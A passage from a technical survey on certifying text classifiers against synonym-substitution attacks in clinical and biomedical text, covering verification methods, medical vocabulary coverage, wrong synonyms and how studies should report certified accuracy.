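Under interval bound propagation (IBP), a fixed network keeps all its certificates when words are removed from the synonym table. Removing words from a synonym set can only raise the minimum and lower the maximum of each coordinate, so the new box lies inside the old one. The rules for affine layers, ReLU, products and softmax all turn narrower input intervals into output intervals that are no wider. The simplex used by Huang and colleagues also stays inside the original when entries are removed, because it can only lose corners.

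With zonotopes, removing a synonym can lose the certificate, because the slope of the band that encloses ReLU depends on the input range. Suppose the difference between two class scores is ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.05, which is always at least 0.05. If x ranges from −1 to 1, the lower edge of the band is 0.5x, and the verifier proves the lower bound of 0.05. If removing a synonym narrows the range to between −1 and 0.5, the slope drops to 1/3. The lower bound at x = 0.5 is then 0.167 − 0.25 + 0.05 = −0.033. This looser bound loses the certificate, even though the classifier is still robust.

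Randomised smoothing can also break the order because a change to the table may change the classifier. SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, builds its sampling sets from chains of synonyms. Suppose "severe", "serious" and "grave" form a small group, and the base classifier labels a message urgent with either of the first two words but routine with "grave". If a patient writes "grave", two thirds of the random copies are labelled urgent. All three words share a sampling set, so this majority is enough to certify that label. If the developer removes the links to "grave", every copy contains "grave" and is labelled routine. The message is then certified with the wrong label, and certified accuracy falls.

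In larger groups, removing entries can also change the overlaps. If two synonyms lose a shared neighbour, each may replace it with a different word, so their sampling sets overlap less. A developer can avoid both effects by keeping the sampling sets fixed and removing words only from the synonym sets. The smallest overlap is then the minimum over fewer synonyms, so it can only stay the same or rise.

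### General embeddings and WordNet

Most certification experiments take synonyms from a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space. A word must occur often enough in the training texts to get a useful vector, which is a problem for technical terms. *Evaluation and Cross-Comparison of Lexical Entities of Biological Interest (LexEBI)* counts how many terms from biological databases occur in Medline, a collection of biomedical abstracts, and in the British National Corpus, a collection of general English. Medline contained 27,750 of the chemical names and 4,856 of the enzyme names, while the British corpus contained 2,014 and 122. Medline was 24 times as large, which explains part of the difference. Developers also usually train general embeddings on far more text than the British corpus contains.

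Counter-fitting adjusts word vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It can't add words that have no vector, and it doesn't directly correct technical pairs missing from the lists. Nearly half the words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary have no listed synonym, but this share is a poor guide to coverage of running text, since common words occur far more often than rare ones.

WordNet, a hand-built dictionary database, groups words by meaning. A program can build a word's synonym set by collecting the other members of every group that contains it. This avoids confusing synonyms with antonyms, but Burgun and Bodenreider (2001), in *Mapping the UMLS Semantic Network into General Ontologies*, found that WordNet contained only 2% of the health disorders in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). Their count gives a rare disease subtype the same weight as asthma, so WordNet must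 cover a much larger share of the disorders that patients mention in ordinary messages, although a rare term can still decide a label.

Technical verbs are often missing too. *The BioLexicon*, a paper on a biomedical dictionary, gives "methylate" and "phosphorylate" as verbs that general dictionaries are unlikely to contain. These coverage figures all concern biomedicine, so they don't show how large the gap is for legal or engineering terms.

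### Embeddings trained on medical text

Training on clinical notes gives technical words and abbreviations their own vectors. Schumacher and Dredze (2019), in *Learning unsupervised contextual representations for medical synonym discovery*, trained several models on 213,466 hospital notes. They tested the models on phrases that annotators had marked as disorders and linked to UMLS concepts. For each phrase, they ranked the others by similarity and counted a match as correct if both phrases referred to the same concept.

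Word2vec, which learns one vector per word, ranked a correct phrase first for 30.9% of 1,275 phrases. Simply comparing three-letter sequences did slightly better, at 33.7%. ELMo, a neural language model that reads words letter by letter, reached 45.3%. It found "shortness of breath" for "difficulty breathing" and "fractures rib" for "rib fx".

ELMo's best result came from its first layer, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of the surrounding sentence and so suits a synonym table. The deeper layers scored below 30%. Even the first layer's top match was wrong more than half the time, and the candidates were all phrases that annotators had already marked as disorders. Choosing among all the words in a hospital's notes would be harder. A table built from unchecked nearest neighbours would cover more clinical words but also contain many wrong entries.

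### The UMLS

The UMLS collects terms from medical vocabularies and gives all names for one concept the same identifier. It contained about 4.4 million concepts and 16 million names from 218 vocabularies in 25 languages, according to *The Unified Medical Language System at 30 Years* (Jing, 2021). To build a synonym set, a program looks up a term's identifier and collects the other English names that share it.

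UMLS synonym sets are often small. *Rewriting and suppressing UMLS terms for improved biomedical term identification* reports 2,696,820 English terms for 1,294,936 concepts in a 2007 edition, after merging terms that differed only in capital letters or punctuation. That is an average of about 2.1 names per concept, or roughly one alternative for each name.

Blair, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying the Impact and Extent of Undocumented Biomedical Synonymy*, estimated that over 90% of the synonym relations for diseases and drugs were missing from the vocabularies within the UMLS. They used a method that biologists use to count unseen species. If two independent lists contain 100 synonyms each and share 10, the full population is probably about 100 × 100 / 10 = 1,000. The lists together contain 190, so about 81% are missing. Blair and colleagues' model is more elaborate, because it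 allows for some terms being easier to find than others and for vocabularies with similar biases.

The estimate counts rare synonyms as well as common ones, so it doesn't mean that 90% of the terms in a clinical note lack a listed alternative. It also depends on the model's assumptions about how people compiled the vocabularies. The errors of MetaMap, a program that matches phrases to UMLS concepts, provide a more direct measure. Blair and colleagues traced 14% of its errors on one collection of disease names, and 34% on another, to missing synonyms. They consider these figures lower limits, because even an expert may not recognise an unlisted synonym.

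Sometimes the UMLS contains two names for the same thing but does not connect them. *Determining correspondences between high-frequency MedDRA concepts and SNOMED* compares MedDRA, a vocabulary for reporting drug side effects, with SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary. About 30% of the MedDRA terms that the UMLS had not matched to SNOMED CT had an exact counterpart there. For example, "dysphemia" and "stuttering" had different identifiers, so a synonym table built from identifiers would not list one under the other.

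Term lists can also fail to match real documents. In *Identifying relevant medical reports from an assorted report collection*, Bashyam, Morioka and colleagues (2007) searched 1,197 clinical reports for about 700,000 terms from the UMLS. They found none in 106 of the reports, and suggest short texts, missing terms and typing errors as reasons. If a developer used only this list as a synonym table, it would contain no substitutions for those 106 reports, and each one that the classifier labelled correctly would count as certified.

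Medical vocabularies can also lack the words patients use. In *Evaluation of Controlled Vocabulary Resources for Development of a Consumer Entry Vocabulary*, an extended version of the UMLS directly matched 27 of 86 terms that consumers used for diabetes and 39 of 125 terms that physicians used, about 31% in each case. These results date from 2001, and the researchers had already corrected misspellings such as "suger diabetes".

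### Terms of several words

The certificates for word substitution only cover replacing one word with another, while medical synonyms are often phrases. Bashyam and colleagues give "heart attack", "myocardial infarction", "heart infarction" and "AMI" as names for one UMLS concept. To cover the first two, a one-word table would have to list "heart" under "myocardial" and "attack" under "infarction". Those entries would also allow "myocardial attack", which nobody is likely to write, and let "cerebral infarction" become "cerebral attack". No one-word table can cover "AMI", because replacing a two-word name with it shortens the text.

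Even finding the phrases is difficult. Tsuji, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a RadLex-Based Named Entity Recognition Tool for Mining Textual Radiology Reports*, marked the multi-word terms in 400 radiology reports and tested how many a dictionary program could find. With SNOMED CT and the drug vocabulary RxNorm, it found 16.4%. Adding RadLex, a radiology vocabulary, raised this to 18.8%, and adding a general dictionary based on WordNet raised it to 19.0%. The annotators also marked shorter terms inside longer ones, such as "upper lobe" in "right upper lobe", which made the test stricter.

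Terms from the reports themselves helped much more. When Tsuji and colleagues added the terms the program had missed and removed some false matches, the share of terms it found in 100 new reports rose from 19.6% to 51.0%. A hospital could similarly collect terms from its own notes, but it would still have to decide which ones are synonyms.

Once the phrases are in the table, a program can treat each as a single unit. SAFER's proof still works because it counts possible copies and doesn't depend on their length. But the program must divide every allowed text into the same units, or replacing one phrase could change how it groups the words next to that phrase. IBP can handle phrases of different lengths in a network that adds up word vectors, since a phrase contributes the sum of its vectors. In a convolutional network, a longer phrase shifts the position of every later word.

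A simpler solution is to replace every listed name with its concept identifier before the text reaches the classifier. All listed names for a concept then produce the same input, so swapping one for another cannot change the label. Chains like the one that linked "good" to "bad" in general English can link UMLS concepts only when a name belongs to several concepts.

Bashyam and colleagues used a similar method to find reports about brain tumours. Their classifier had an F1 score of 0.938 with words as input, 0.903 with concept identifiers alone and 0.947 with both. The combined version used 14,847 features and the word version 25,804, which suggests that identifiers replaced many of the words rather than adding to them. If so, the combined version was robust by design to most listed synonyms without losing accuracy, though it still had no protection against unlisted ones.

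### Abbreviations

A table can list "fx" as a synonym for "fracture", but an ambiguous abbreviation such as "MS" would link unrelated terms, and replacing it with an identifier would require choosing one meaning. Ordinary terms can also be ambiguous. Schumacher and Dredze point out that "stroke" usually means a cerebrovascular accident but can also mean heat stroke. In tests by Blair and colleagues, ambiguous terms caused 26% of MetaMap's errors on the first collection and 38% on the second, while missing synonyms caused 14% and 34%.

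The formal definition allows a synonym set to depend on the whole text. Jia and colleagues already rely on this when they use a language model to filter out unlikely replacements at test time. A program could likewise infer what "MS" means from the original note and list only replacements that fit that meaning. IBP would then certify the note against those replacements, but if the program misread the abbreviation, the certificate would cover the wrong ones.

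Smoothing is harder to adapt because a smoothed classifier has access only to its input text, which may already contain substitutions. If the sampling set of "MS" depends on nearby words, replacing one of those words can change which copies the program draws for "MS". SAFER's proof does not cover this case because it requires each word's sampling set to depend only on that word.

### Drug names, spelling variants and new terms

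A patient may write "Tylenol" where a doctor writes "acetaminophen", or "paracetamol" in Britain. RxNorm links US brand names to their ingredients, so it is a better source for synonym sets than WordNet or general embeddings. But brand names differ between countries and change over time, so a hospital outside the US would need a local list.

Rules can cover many spelling variants. *The BioLexicon* lists four forms of one verb: "co-localise", "colocalise", "co-localize" and "colocalize". If a program removes hyphens and converts British to American spelling before classification, all four become the same input, so the guarantee is exact for these variants. But such rules can also merge names that differ in meaning, particularly short gene names. Misspellings are too varied to list completely.

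New terms appear constantly. *The BioLexicon* describes programs that searched the abstracts in about 15 million Medline records and found 70,105 variants of gene and protein names that were not in the databases. A synonym table from 2019 has no entry for "COVID-19", so a certificate computed with that table does not cover replacing "coronavirus disease" with "COVID-19".

Standard dictionaries also lack many terms that are not new. *KneeTex* cites a study of medical records in which a program that covered medical words, common words and names failed to recognise over 20% of the words. The researchers judged that almost 78% of the unrecognised words were probably correctly spelled medical terms.

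### What methods without a table can cover

Like Bouri and Saoud, Zeng and colleagues reject the assumption that a defender knows the attacker's synonyms. Some attacks allow up to 50 synonyms per word, and others generate replacements with BERT. Their masking method, RanMASK, therefore covers any replacement of a limited number of words. CERT-ED, the deletion method, also covers insertions and deletions. The table shows how much of these methods' limits some unlisted changes would use, counting whole words and assuming a 90% deletion rate for CERT-ED.

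| Change | RanMASK | CERT-ED | Lead CERT-ED needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| dyspnoea → dyspnea | 1 word | 1 edit | 0.20 |
| fracture → fx | 1 word | 1 edit | 0.20 |
| myocardial infarction → heart attack | 2 words | 2 edits | 0.38 |
| myocardial infarction → AMI | not covered | 2 edits | 0.38 |
| dyspnoea → shortness of breath | not covered | 3 edits | 0.54 |

These methods can cover a new drug name or a misspelling that nobody has listed. Their main drawback is that each edit to a repeated term counts against the certified radius. If a discharge summary mentions "myocardial infarction" four times, changing every mention to "heart attack" takes eight edits, but CERT-ED can certify at most six at this deletion rate. A table-based certificate can allow every mention to change at once.

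Ye and colleagues suggest covering words missing from the table by adding an "unknown word" symbol to every synonym set. But if every word may change at once, this makes certificates almost worthless, because any two texts of the same length could turn into the same row of unknown-word symbols. If both texts were certified, both would need to have the same label as that row, so the classifier could not certify both an urgent message and a routine one of the same length. A useful certificate would need a cap on the number of unknown words.

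A developer could also combine the two approaches by first replacing listed names with concept identifiers and then applying CERT-ED. Swapping listed synonyms would then count as zero edits, leaving the whole radius for unlisted changes. A misspelling inside a phrase could count as more than one edit, because "heart attak" would no longer become an identifier. Smoothing would still reduce accuracy and require thousands of classifier runs.

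### What a study should report

A study of specialised text should report what share of the words in its test documents have no synonyms in the table. It should report this share and the typical number of synonyms per word separately for technical and ordinary words, because an overall average of five synonyms could combine eight for words such as "bad" with none for drug names.

These numbers measure how many replacements the table contains, but not whether people use them. To measure coverage, researchers could start with notes in which annotators have linked terms to concepts, as in the data that Schumacher and Dredze used. They would collect pairs of different wordings for the same concept and count how many the table lists. If it lists 60 of 200, coverage is 30%. The notes should come from the same kind of writer as the texts to be classified, since a table that covers doctors' abbreviations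 may miss what patients write.

Researchers should also report certified accuracy separately for texts whose decisive terms have synonyms in the table. Clinicians could mark the words that determine the correct label before anyone looks at the table. The following figures are hypothetical.

| Messages | Share of test set | Labelled correctly | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive term has no alternative | 70% | 90% | 88% |
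| Decisive term has alternatives | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 76.6% |

Among messages where the test included replacements for the most important word, only half have a certificate for the correct label. The overall figure of 76.6%, which would compare well with results on film reviews, also counts messages where the test included no such replacements.

For methods that respect the order of the tables, researchers can also test one trained network with a series of growing tables. They might start with general synonyms, then add UMLS names, local abbreviations and common misspellings. Certified accuracy can only stay the same or fall at each step. If it fell from 77% to 40% when the local abbreviations were added, at least 37% of the messages would have been certified earlier only because the table lacked those abbreviations.

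## Which substitutions keep the clinical or technical meaning?

Adding entries to a synonym table makes a certificate cover more texts. But if an entry is wrong, such as "hypotension" listed as a synonym for "hypertension", the certificate proves that the classifier ignores a difference it should detect.

Let y(x) be the correct label of a text x, and suppose the table allows a text x′ with y(x′) ≠ y(x). A certificate for the classifier f at x guarantees that f(x′) = f(x), so f must make an error, called a false invariance, on at least one of the two texts.

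Certified accuracy can be high despite this error if one of the conditions is rare. Suppose a clinic classifies patients' messages to decide whether to send a leaflet on hypertension or one on hypotension, and the messages differ only in the name of the condition. If 95% of them mention hypertension, certified accuracy can be 95% even though every patient with hypotension gets the wrong leaflet.

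Training against the worst case can create the error. Suppose a classifier gives "hypertension" the score a and "hypotension" the score −a, with a at least 0 and both conditions equally common. If each word is in the other's synonym set, the training loss is

(1 − κ) ln(1 + e⁻ᵃ) + κ ln(1 + eᵃ),

where κ is the weight of the worst case. For κ below one half, the loss is smallest at a = ln((1 − κ)/κ), which is 1.39 for κ = 0.2. For κ of one half or more, it is smallest at a = 0, where the classifier can't tell the conditions apart. Jia and colleagues used κ = 0.8 for film reviews. Without the wrong entry, training would keep increasing a.

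### Why opposites end up close together

An embedding program learns a word's vector from the words that occur near it. Doctors write about high and low blood pressure in similar sentences, but patients use different sentences to describe high blood pressure. The following counts are hypothetical and treat "high blood pressure" as a single unit.

| Term | near "history" | near "chronic" | near "dizziness" | near "salt" |
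|---|---|---|---|---|
| hypertension | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| hypotension | 40 | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| high blood pressure | 10 | 5 | 30 | 25 |

The cosine similarity between the embeddings for "hypertension" and "hypotension" is 0.87, but between "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" it is 0.54. With a threshold of 0.8, the synonym table for "hypertension" would include "hypotension", the opposite condition, and omit "high blood pressure", the term a patient would use.

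Counter-fitting corrects this for pairs on its lists of synonyms and antonyms. Using words from news articles, Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how well cosine similarity in the counter-fitted space separates valid synonyms from other words. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.98 when the other words were antonyms, but only 0.63 when they were synonyms of a different sense of the word.

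The antonyms in this test came from WordNet, so the 0.98 applies to opposites that a general dictionary lists. A developer could use prefixes to add many medical opposites to the lists, such as "hyperkalaemia" and "hypokalaemia" (high and low potassium) or "tachycardia" and "bradycardia" (fast and slow heartbeat).

Antonym lists don't catch substitutions between terms that differ in meaning but aren't opposites. In heart reports, "RA" usually stands for the right atrium and "RV" for the right ventricle, so "dilated RA" and "dilated RV" describe different findings. Schumacher and Dredze nevertheless cite this pair as an example of medical synonyms that look alike.

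### How people rated the substitutions

The clearest evidence that common substitution methods produce wrong synonyms comes from general English. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) studied four attacks on BERT classifiers for news topics and Yelp reviews. For each attack, crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged 100 pairs of original and replacement words, plus 100 more replacements, each shown in an eleven-word passage. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each change preserved the meaning, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

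| Attack | Source of replacements | Average rating in context | Rated above 5 in context | Estimated share of valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 2.70 | 13% | slightly less than 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 suggestions from BERT | 2.55 | 7% | below 2% |
| BAE | 50 suggestions from BERT | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

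The last column is the source of the widely quoted finding that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning. No one rated whole texts. Hauser and colleagues called an attack valid only if every replacement in it was valid, and estimated the share as

Σᵢ p(i) × vⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words and v is the share of valid replacements. With v = 24%, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, one that changes two has 5.8%, and one that changes three has 1.4%.

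The formula assumes that replacements are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate of the share of valid attacks too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes in one sentence. But it can also make the estimate too low. If half the texts had a v of 48% and the other half 0%, the average would still be 24%, but 11.5% of two-word attacks would be valid instead of 5.8%. The ratings are stronger evidence that most attacks change the meaning than they are for the exact percentages.

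These results don't contradict the earlier test by Alzantot and colleagues, in which 92.3% of volunteers' answers matched the original sentiment. Alzantot and colleagues used a different attack and asked about the label, whereas Hauser and colleagues asked about the meaning. A replacement can change what a reviewer says about a film and still leave the review negative. For a certificate, a replacement is invalid only if it changes the label.

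Crowdworkers also need clear instructions. In a first trial, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues then added a note explaining that a word can fit the same sentence without preserving its meaning.

Attack results depend on how strictly the attack checks meaning. TextFooler compares each altered text with the previous version, so small changes can add up. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare with the original text instead, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. With stricter limits on word and sentence similarity, it fell to 7.5% and 11.1%. Some of BERT's apparent fragility therefore came from replacements that readers would reject. The stricter limits may also have excluded valid replacements, since the crowdworkers accepted some with lower similarity scores.

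### Do the attacks use real synonyms?

To explain these ratings, Chiang and Lee examined the replacements in 4,140 news texts altered by PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet. Only about 20% of the 26,600 replaced words got a synonym for the sense used in the text. Another 75% got a synonym for a different sense, and about 4% got a different form of the same word.

WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for "recommend" in the sense of praising something, and "urge" and "advocate" as synonyms in the sense of advising an action. In a review that reads "I highly recommend it", only "commend" fits, but a synonym table that combines the senses would allow all three.

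Chiang and Lee also examined the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of words that TextFooler had replaced. On average, only 0.22 were synonyms for the sense used in the text. Another 1.01 were synonyms for a different sense, 1.55 were other forms of the same word, and 27.22 were in none of these groups. None were antonyms, so counter-fitting had removed the words with opposite meanings.

The count uses WordNet as its standard. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the 27 unclassified neighbours, and a word can be an acceptable replacement even if WordNet does not list it as a synonym. The same method would be much less reliable for medical text, because WordNet lacks most medical terms and would leave many correct synonyms unclassified. Jia and colleagues allowed only eight neighbours rather than thirty, so their table probably contains a smaller share of wrong entries.

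Even a small share of wrong entries can matter, because a certificate covers every entry at once. A correct classifier can lose its certificate because of a single wrong entry that changes the label. Suppose a note has 20 replaceable words with four alternatives each, and 1% of all entries are wrong. The chance that at least one of the 80 alternatives is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or 55%.

### The same swap can be valid for one label and wrong for another

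Replacing one cancer with another makes a diagnosis label wrong but does not change the study design. The same is true of changing "asthma" to "diabetes" in the earlier example. A case-control study, for instance, still compares people who have a disease with people who do not.

Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) built a test on this distinction in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*. Their classifier can give an article several of 61 labels for publication types and study designs. The classifier uses SPECTER2, a pretrained encoder for scientific documents, and reads the title, the abstract and details such as the journal and keywords. The collection contains 166,192 articles, including 33,205 in the test set.

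The program MetaMap finds terms for drugs and chemicals, anatomy, disorders, genes, places and physiology. The test then replaces 30%, 50% or 100% of them with either a UMLS synonym or a different concept of the same type. In one example, "colorectal cancer" becomes "large intestine cancer" as a synonym and "Malignant neoplasm of dome of urinary bladder stage IV" as a different concept. The hardest test replaces every term with a different concept, then deletes, inserts or swaps words at random.

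Ming and colleagues compared ordinary training with three alternatives. Masking replaces the medical terms in half of the training articles with markers such as "disorder". Adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to predict the article's topic, and adjusts the encoder to make that prediction harder. The third alternative combines both methods. The table gives F1 scores pooled over all labels, and the share of labels that the classifier assigned correctly before the changes but missed afterwards.

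| Training | F1, original text | F1, hardest test | Change in F1 | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.573 | −0.095 | 25.4% |
| Masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | −0.067 | 20.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | −0.095 | 25.3% |
| Combined | 0.671 | 0.604 | −0.067 | 19.9% |

For the milder tests, the paper plots the changes in F1 without giving exact values. When the test replaced at least 50% of the terms, masking and the combined method lost less F1 than the other two, and the gap was largest when it replaced every term with a different concept.

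Masking therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain. Both the masking and the test use MetaMap to find terms from the same six groups, so the gain might be smaller for other changes. Masking every training article instead of half lowered F1 to 0.661 on original text and 0.591 on the hardest test. Random deletion may have removed words such as "randomized", so some of the lost labels may reflect missing evidence.

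The drop in F1 varied between labels. For randomised controlled trials in humans, F1 fell by 0.192 with ordinary training and by 0.101 with masking. For case-control studies, it fell by 0.102 with ordinary training and by 0.070 with masking. For cohort studies, it fell by only 0.02 with adversarial training.

Some study types legitimately depend on details that look like topic words. For example, "a 45-year-old man" suggests a report about a single patient. In one article about a randomised trial in pigs, the classifier with ordinary training gave the correct "veterinary" label a probability of 0.559. With the combined method, which had learned to rely less on words about animals, the probability fell to 0.495 and the classifier missed the label. Replacing "pigs" with "patients" would leave the "randomised" label correct but make the "veterinary" label wrong.

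### Abbreviations, severity and negation

As with "MS", the right replacement for "RA" depends on the note, because "RA" can mean rheumatoid arthritis or right atrium. Schumacher and Dredze point out that the deciding information may be outside the sentence, or even outside the text. For example, "stroke" is more likely to mean heat stroke if the patient is an infant. When they added diagnosis codes from the patient's record to one version of their ELMo model, the share of phrases with a correct synonym among the top 50 candidates rose from 71.9% to 76.2%.

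Severity words cause errors that antonym lists can miss. "Mild" and "severe" are opposites, but "moderate" is not the opposite of either. All three occur before the same symptoms, so an embedding may place them close together. Replacing "severe" with "moderate" can change an urgency label, though it doesn't affect a body-part label. The replacement for colorectal cancer above would also be wrong for a severity label because it adds "stage IV".

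Replacing a word that marks negation can reverse a finding. "Patient denies chest pain" and "patient reports chest pain" differ only in the verb, and both verbs occur in similar places in clinical notes. The same is true of "with" and "without". A developer can remove such words from the table, since a classifier rarely needs protection against someone replacing "without" with "with".

Negation also affects whether a general term can replace a specific one. According to Schumacher and Dredze, "diabetes" and "diabetes type 2" can refer to the same condition or to different ones, depending on the context. If a patient has type 2 diabetes, a note that says "diabetes" is less detailed but still true. But changing "no type 2 diabetes" to "no diabetes" may make a note false, because the patient could have type 1.

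A synonym set can allow a substitution in one direction only, for example by letting "diabetes" replace "type 2 diabetes" but not the reverse. Interval bound propagation (IBP) can use such a set directly. SAFER, the smoothing method of Ye and colleagues, groups linked words by default, so its randomly altered copies of a text may not preserve the difference between the two terms.

### Two names for one drug, or two drugs of one class

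Brand and generic names are among the safest medical synonyms, but an automatically built list still needs checking. For *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) extracted 2,271 generic drugs and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm, the US drug vocabulary. After several rounds of expert annotation, they kept one brand name for each generic name. Two physicians then reviewed the altered exam questions and removed any that the new name made inaccurate, ambiguous or illogical.

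Replacing a drug's name with a brand name can change the meaning because a brand may contain more than one drug. Percocet combines acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone, so it cannot replace "acetaminophen" in a message that a program screens for opioid use.

The final RABBITS dataset contains 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA, two collections of medical exam questions. Replacing generic drug names with brand names lowered language models' accuracy by 4% on average. The accuracy of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the change.

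The larger models could match brand names to generic names with over 97% accuracy when asked directly, but this did not ensure that they answered questions the same way under either name. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that models had memorised questions from their training data. They found 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of those from MedMCQA in one public training collection. However, accuracy fell more on MedMCQA when the drug names were swapped. If memorisation of the original wording were the cause, accuracy might be expected to fall more on MedQA, unless models had memorised the answers well enough that the changed names made little difference.

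*When helpfulness backfires* (2025) used 550 pairs of brand and generic drug names from RABBITS to test how language models respond to illogical medical requests. The models did not reliably refuse, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the error. As with the exam questions, testing a model's knowledge was a poor way to predict its behaviour.

Two drugs of one class create the opposite problem, because their names often look alike. Many generic names end in a standard suffix that indicates the class, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested how strongly language models rely on these suffixes. They replaced the beginning of a real name, its ending or both with invented syllables, so "ampicillin" became "dimicillin" or "dimiglimto". They then measured how much of the model's response the suffix alone could produce:

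affix score = (p₁ − p₀) / (p₂ − p₀).

Here p₀ is the probability of the drug-related answer for a fully invented name, p₁ for an invented name with the real suffix, and p₂ for the real name. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, the score is 0.86, so the suffix accounts for most of the response.

According to Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51% to 59% of the 653 drugs tested, and appeared to depend on the suffix for another 12% to 18%. In one answer, it attributed the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant, to antazoline, an antihistamine. Mo and colleagues ran this analysis on three small models, so the percentages may differ for larger ones.

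*Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports a similar reliance on names when language models identify the ingredients of Chinese drugs.

A synonym table built from spelling or context could list different drugs as synonyms and miss real synonyms. "Antazoline" and "naphazoline" are different drugs with similar spellings, while "sertraline" shares almost no letters with its brand name, "Zoloft". If the table lists drugs of one class as synonyms, certified training rewards a classifier for making the same prediction when one replaces another. This is harmless if the label is "takes an antibiotic", but not if a pharmacist needs to know which antibiotic.

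Whether two names for the same drug are interchangeable depends on the label being predicted. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined language models' answers to clinicians, caregivers and patients. Among answers that named sertraline or Zoloft, 16.5% of those to clinicians included the brand name, compared with 35.3% of those to patients. For aripiprazole, sold as Abilify, the shares were 13.4% and 36.7%. A classifier that estimates whether a doctor or a patient wrote a message could legitimately use this difference, but one that detects drug interactions should ignore it.

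### Identifiers, expert review and tables for one label set

Concept identifiers avoid the main weakness of embeddings, because "hypertension" and "hypotension" have different identifiers however similar their contexts are. But a program must first link each term to the correct concept. *ArcMAP*, a 2026 study of local names in NHS records, tested several ways to do this. The best embedding model ranked the correct concept first for 92.9% of medications but only 37.0% of laboratory tests. Claude 3.7, a language model, ranked it first for 43.8% of laboratory tests and in the top five for 86.7%. A person building the table could choose from those five, but automatic linking at this accuracy would often treat different tests as the same or names for the same test as different.

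Identifiers also allow the same substitutions whatever label the classifier predicts. They don't allow one cancer to replace another, even when the label is a study design and the change would be harmless, so the certificate covers fewer harmless changes than it could. Brand and generic names count as interchangeable even when the label is the writer's identity and the choice of name helps to predict it.

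Experts can judge such cases, but their instructions should name the label. Asking whether a replacement could change the urgency of a message is more useful than asking whether two words mean the same. A clinician who spent 15 seconds per pair would need about 42 hours to review five candidates for each of 2,000 important terms. Some pairs would take longer because the clinician would have to consider several contexts. Reviewing the replacements in real notes, as the physicians did with the exam questions, would reveal more of these problems.

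A table built for one label set can start from concept identifiers and then add any swaps that don't change the correct label. A table for study designs could list thousands of diseases as interchangeable, while a table for diagnoses would list only names of the same disease. If a classifier assigns several labels using one shared table, each swap must leave all of them correct. The developer could instead give each label its own table and certify each label separately. With the 61 labels above, IBP would then need up to 61 calculations per text instead of one.

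Researchers can test for false invariance by having clinicians write pairs of messages that differ in one term and need different labels, such as one about hypertension and one about hypotension. The share of pairs that the classifier labels the same should be close to zero. This test would also catch encoder faults such as the embedding error that Casadio and colleagues measured. Reporting the share of same-label pairs next to certified accuracy would show whether a classifier had gained its certificates by ignoring important differences.

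### Why context checks are hard to certify

A context check tests whether a replacement fits the surrounding words. Many attacks do this by comparing sentence embeddings before and after the change. Chiang and Lee found that the similarity between these embeddings barely drops when a replacement is wrong. Texts with antonyms scored about as high as texts with synonyms. Even when up to ten words were replaced with random common words, similarity stayed roughly above 0.80, while attacks often set the minimum at about 0.85 or lower. A better check would first identify the original word's sense and then allow only synonyms for that sense.

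Most certificates rely on the product S(x₁) × … × S(xₙ), which is preserved by a check that uses only the original text. Each synonym set is fixed before any word changes, so the choice at one position does not affect the choices at the others. However, such a check does not test whether the replacements still fit after several words have changed.

Suppose a laboratory report says that bacteria show "low resistance" to an antibiotic. "High susceptibility" means roughly the same, so a table might offer "high" for "low" and "susceptibility" for "resistance". Making only one of these substitutions gives "high resistance" or "low susceptibility", which reverses the meaning. Checking the altered text would exclude such phrases, but the allowed texts might then no longer form a product, meaning a set that contains every combination of the allowed words.

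| Text | Keeps the meaning? |
|---|---|
| low resistance | yes |
| high susceptibility | yes |
| high resistance | no |
| low susceptibility | no |

Two separate synonym sets cannot allow exactly the two valid texts. If each set includes its alternative word, their product contains all four texts, and a classifier that labels them correctly cannot be certified. If either set omits its alternative, the product excludes "high susceptibility".

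The product form also makes the worst case quick to find. For a classifier that adds word weights, a program can choose the lowest weight at each position. If a check links each word to its immediate neighbour, the program must also keep the lowest total for every possible choice of the previous word. For 20 words with nine choices each, this takes 19 × 9 × 9 = 1,539 steps, which is still fast. But if the check covers six words on either side, as the language-model filter of Jia and colleagues does, the program may have to track every combination of the last twelve choices, of which there are 9¹², or about 282 billion. Jia and colleagues avoid this by scoring each replacement with the original words around it.

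A verifier can always certify against every combination of the allowed substitutions, which is sound because these include every text that passes the check. But correct classifiers will lose certificates because of texts that the check would have rejected.

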